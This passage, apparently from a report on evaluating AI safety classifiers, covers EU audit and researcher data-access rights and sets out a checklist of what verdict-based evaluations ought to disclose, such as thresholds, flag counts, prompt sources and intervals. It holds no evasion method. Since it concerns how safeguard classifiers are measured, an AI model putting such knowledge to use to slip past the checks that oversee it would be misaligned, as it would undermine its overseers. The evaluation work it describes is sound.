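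European law gives some evaluators firmer rights. Besides the accuracy reports already described, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits and give the auditors access to relevant data. It also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. These rights cover only designated platforms and search engines, not every company that sells a classifier. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits signatories to giving some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators can use these versions to see what a classifier has to stop, but not to see the scores it assigns.

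### What an evaluation based on verdicts should disclose

Until scores are easier to obtain, many evaluations will rely on yes-or-no verdicts. Even basic facts about a classifier may be missing. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues could give a model date for only two of the five services. A report should state which of the following the evaluator could not find out.

- The product, its version, and the dates of the first and last queries.
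- The threshold or setting, whether it is a probability, and whether a higher setting flags more or less content.
- The categories that were switched on, and anything besides the test prompt that the classifier could read.
- What counted as a flag, with separate counts for classifier blocks, the model's own refusals, switches to another model and technical errors.
- The source of the prompts, who labeled them, and how the labels treat borderline requests.
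- The operating point, with counts and exact intervals, plus an interval that allows for shared templates if the test set has them.
- The prevalence behind any figure for precision, accuracy or F1.
- The number of times each prompt was sent and, for a guard that samples its output, the temperature.
- Every modelling assumption behind an estimate, together with the range that remains without it. The example guard's estimated AUC of 0.981, for instance, should appear next to the range of 0.855 to 0.995.
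- The terms of access, including whether the provider saw the prompts beforehand, chose the measures or could delay publication.
- The verdict and label for each prompt, where publishing them is safe, so that others can run paired comparisons.
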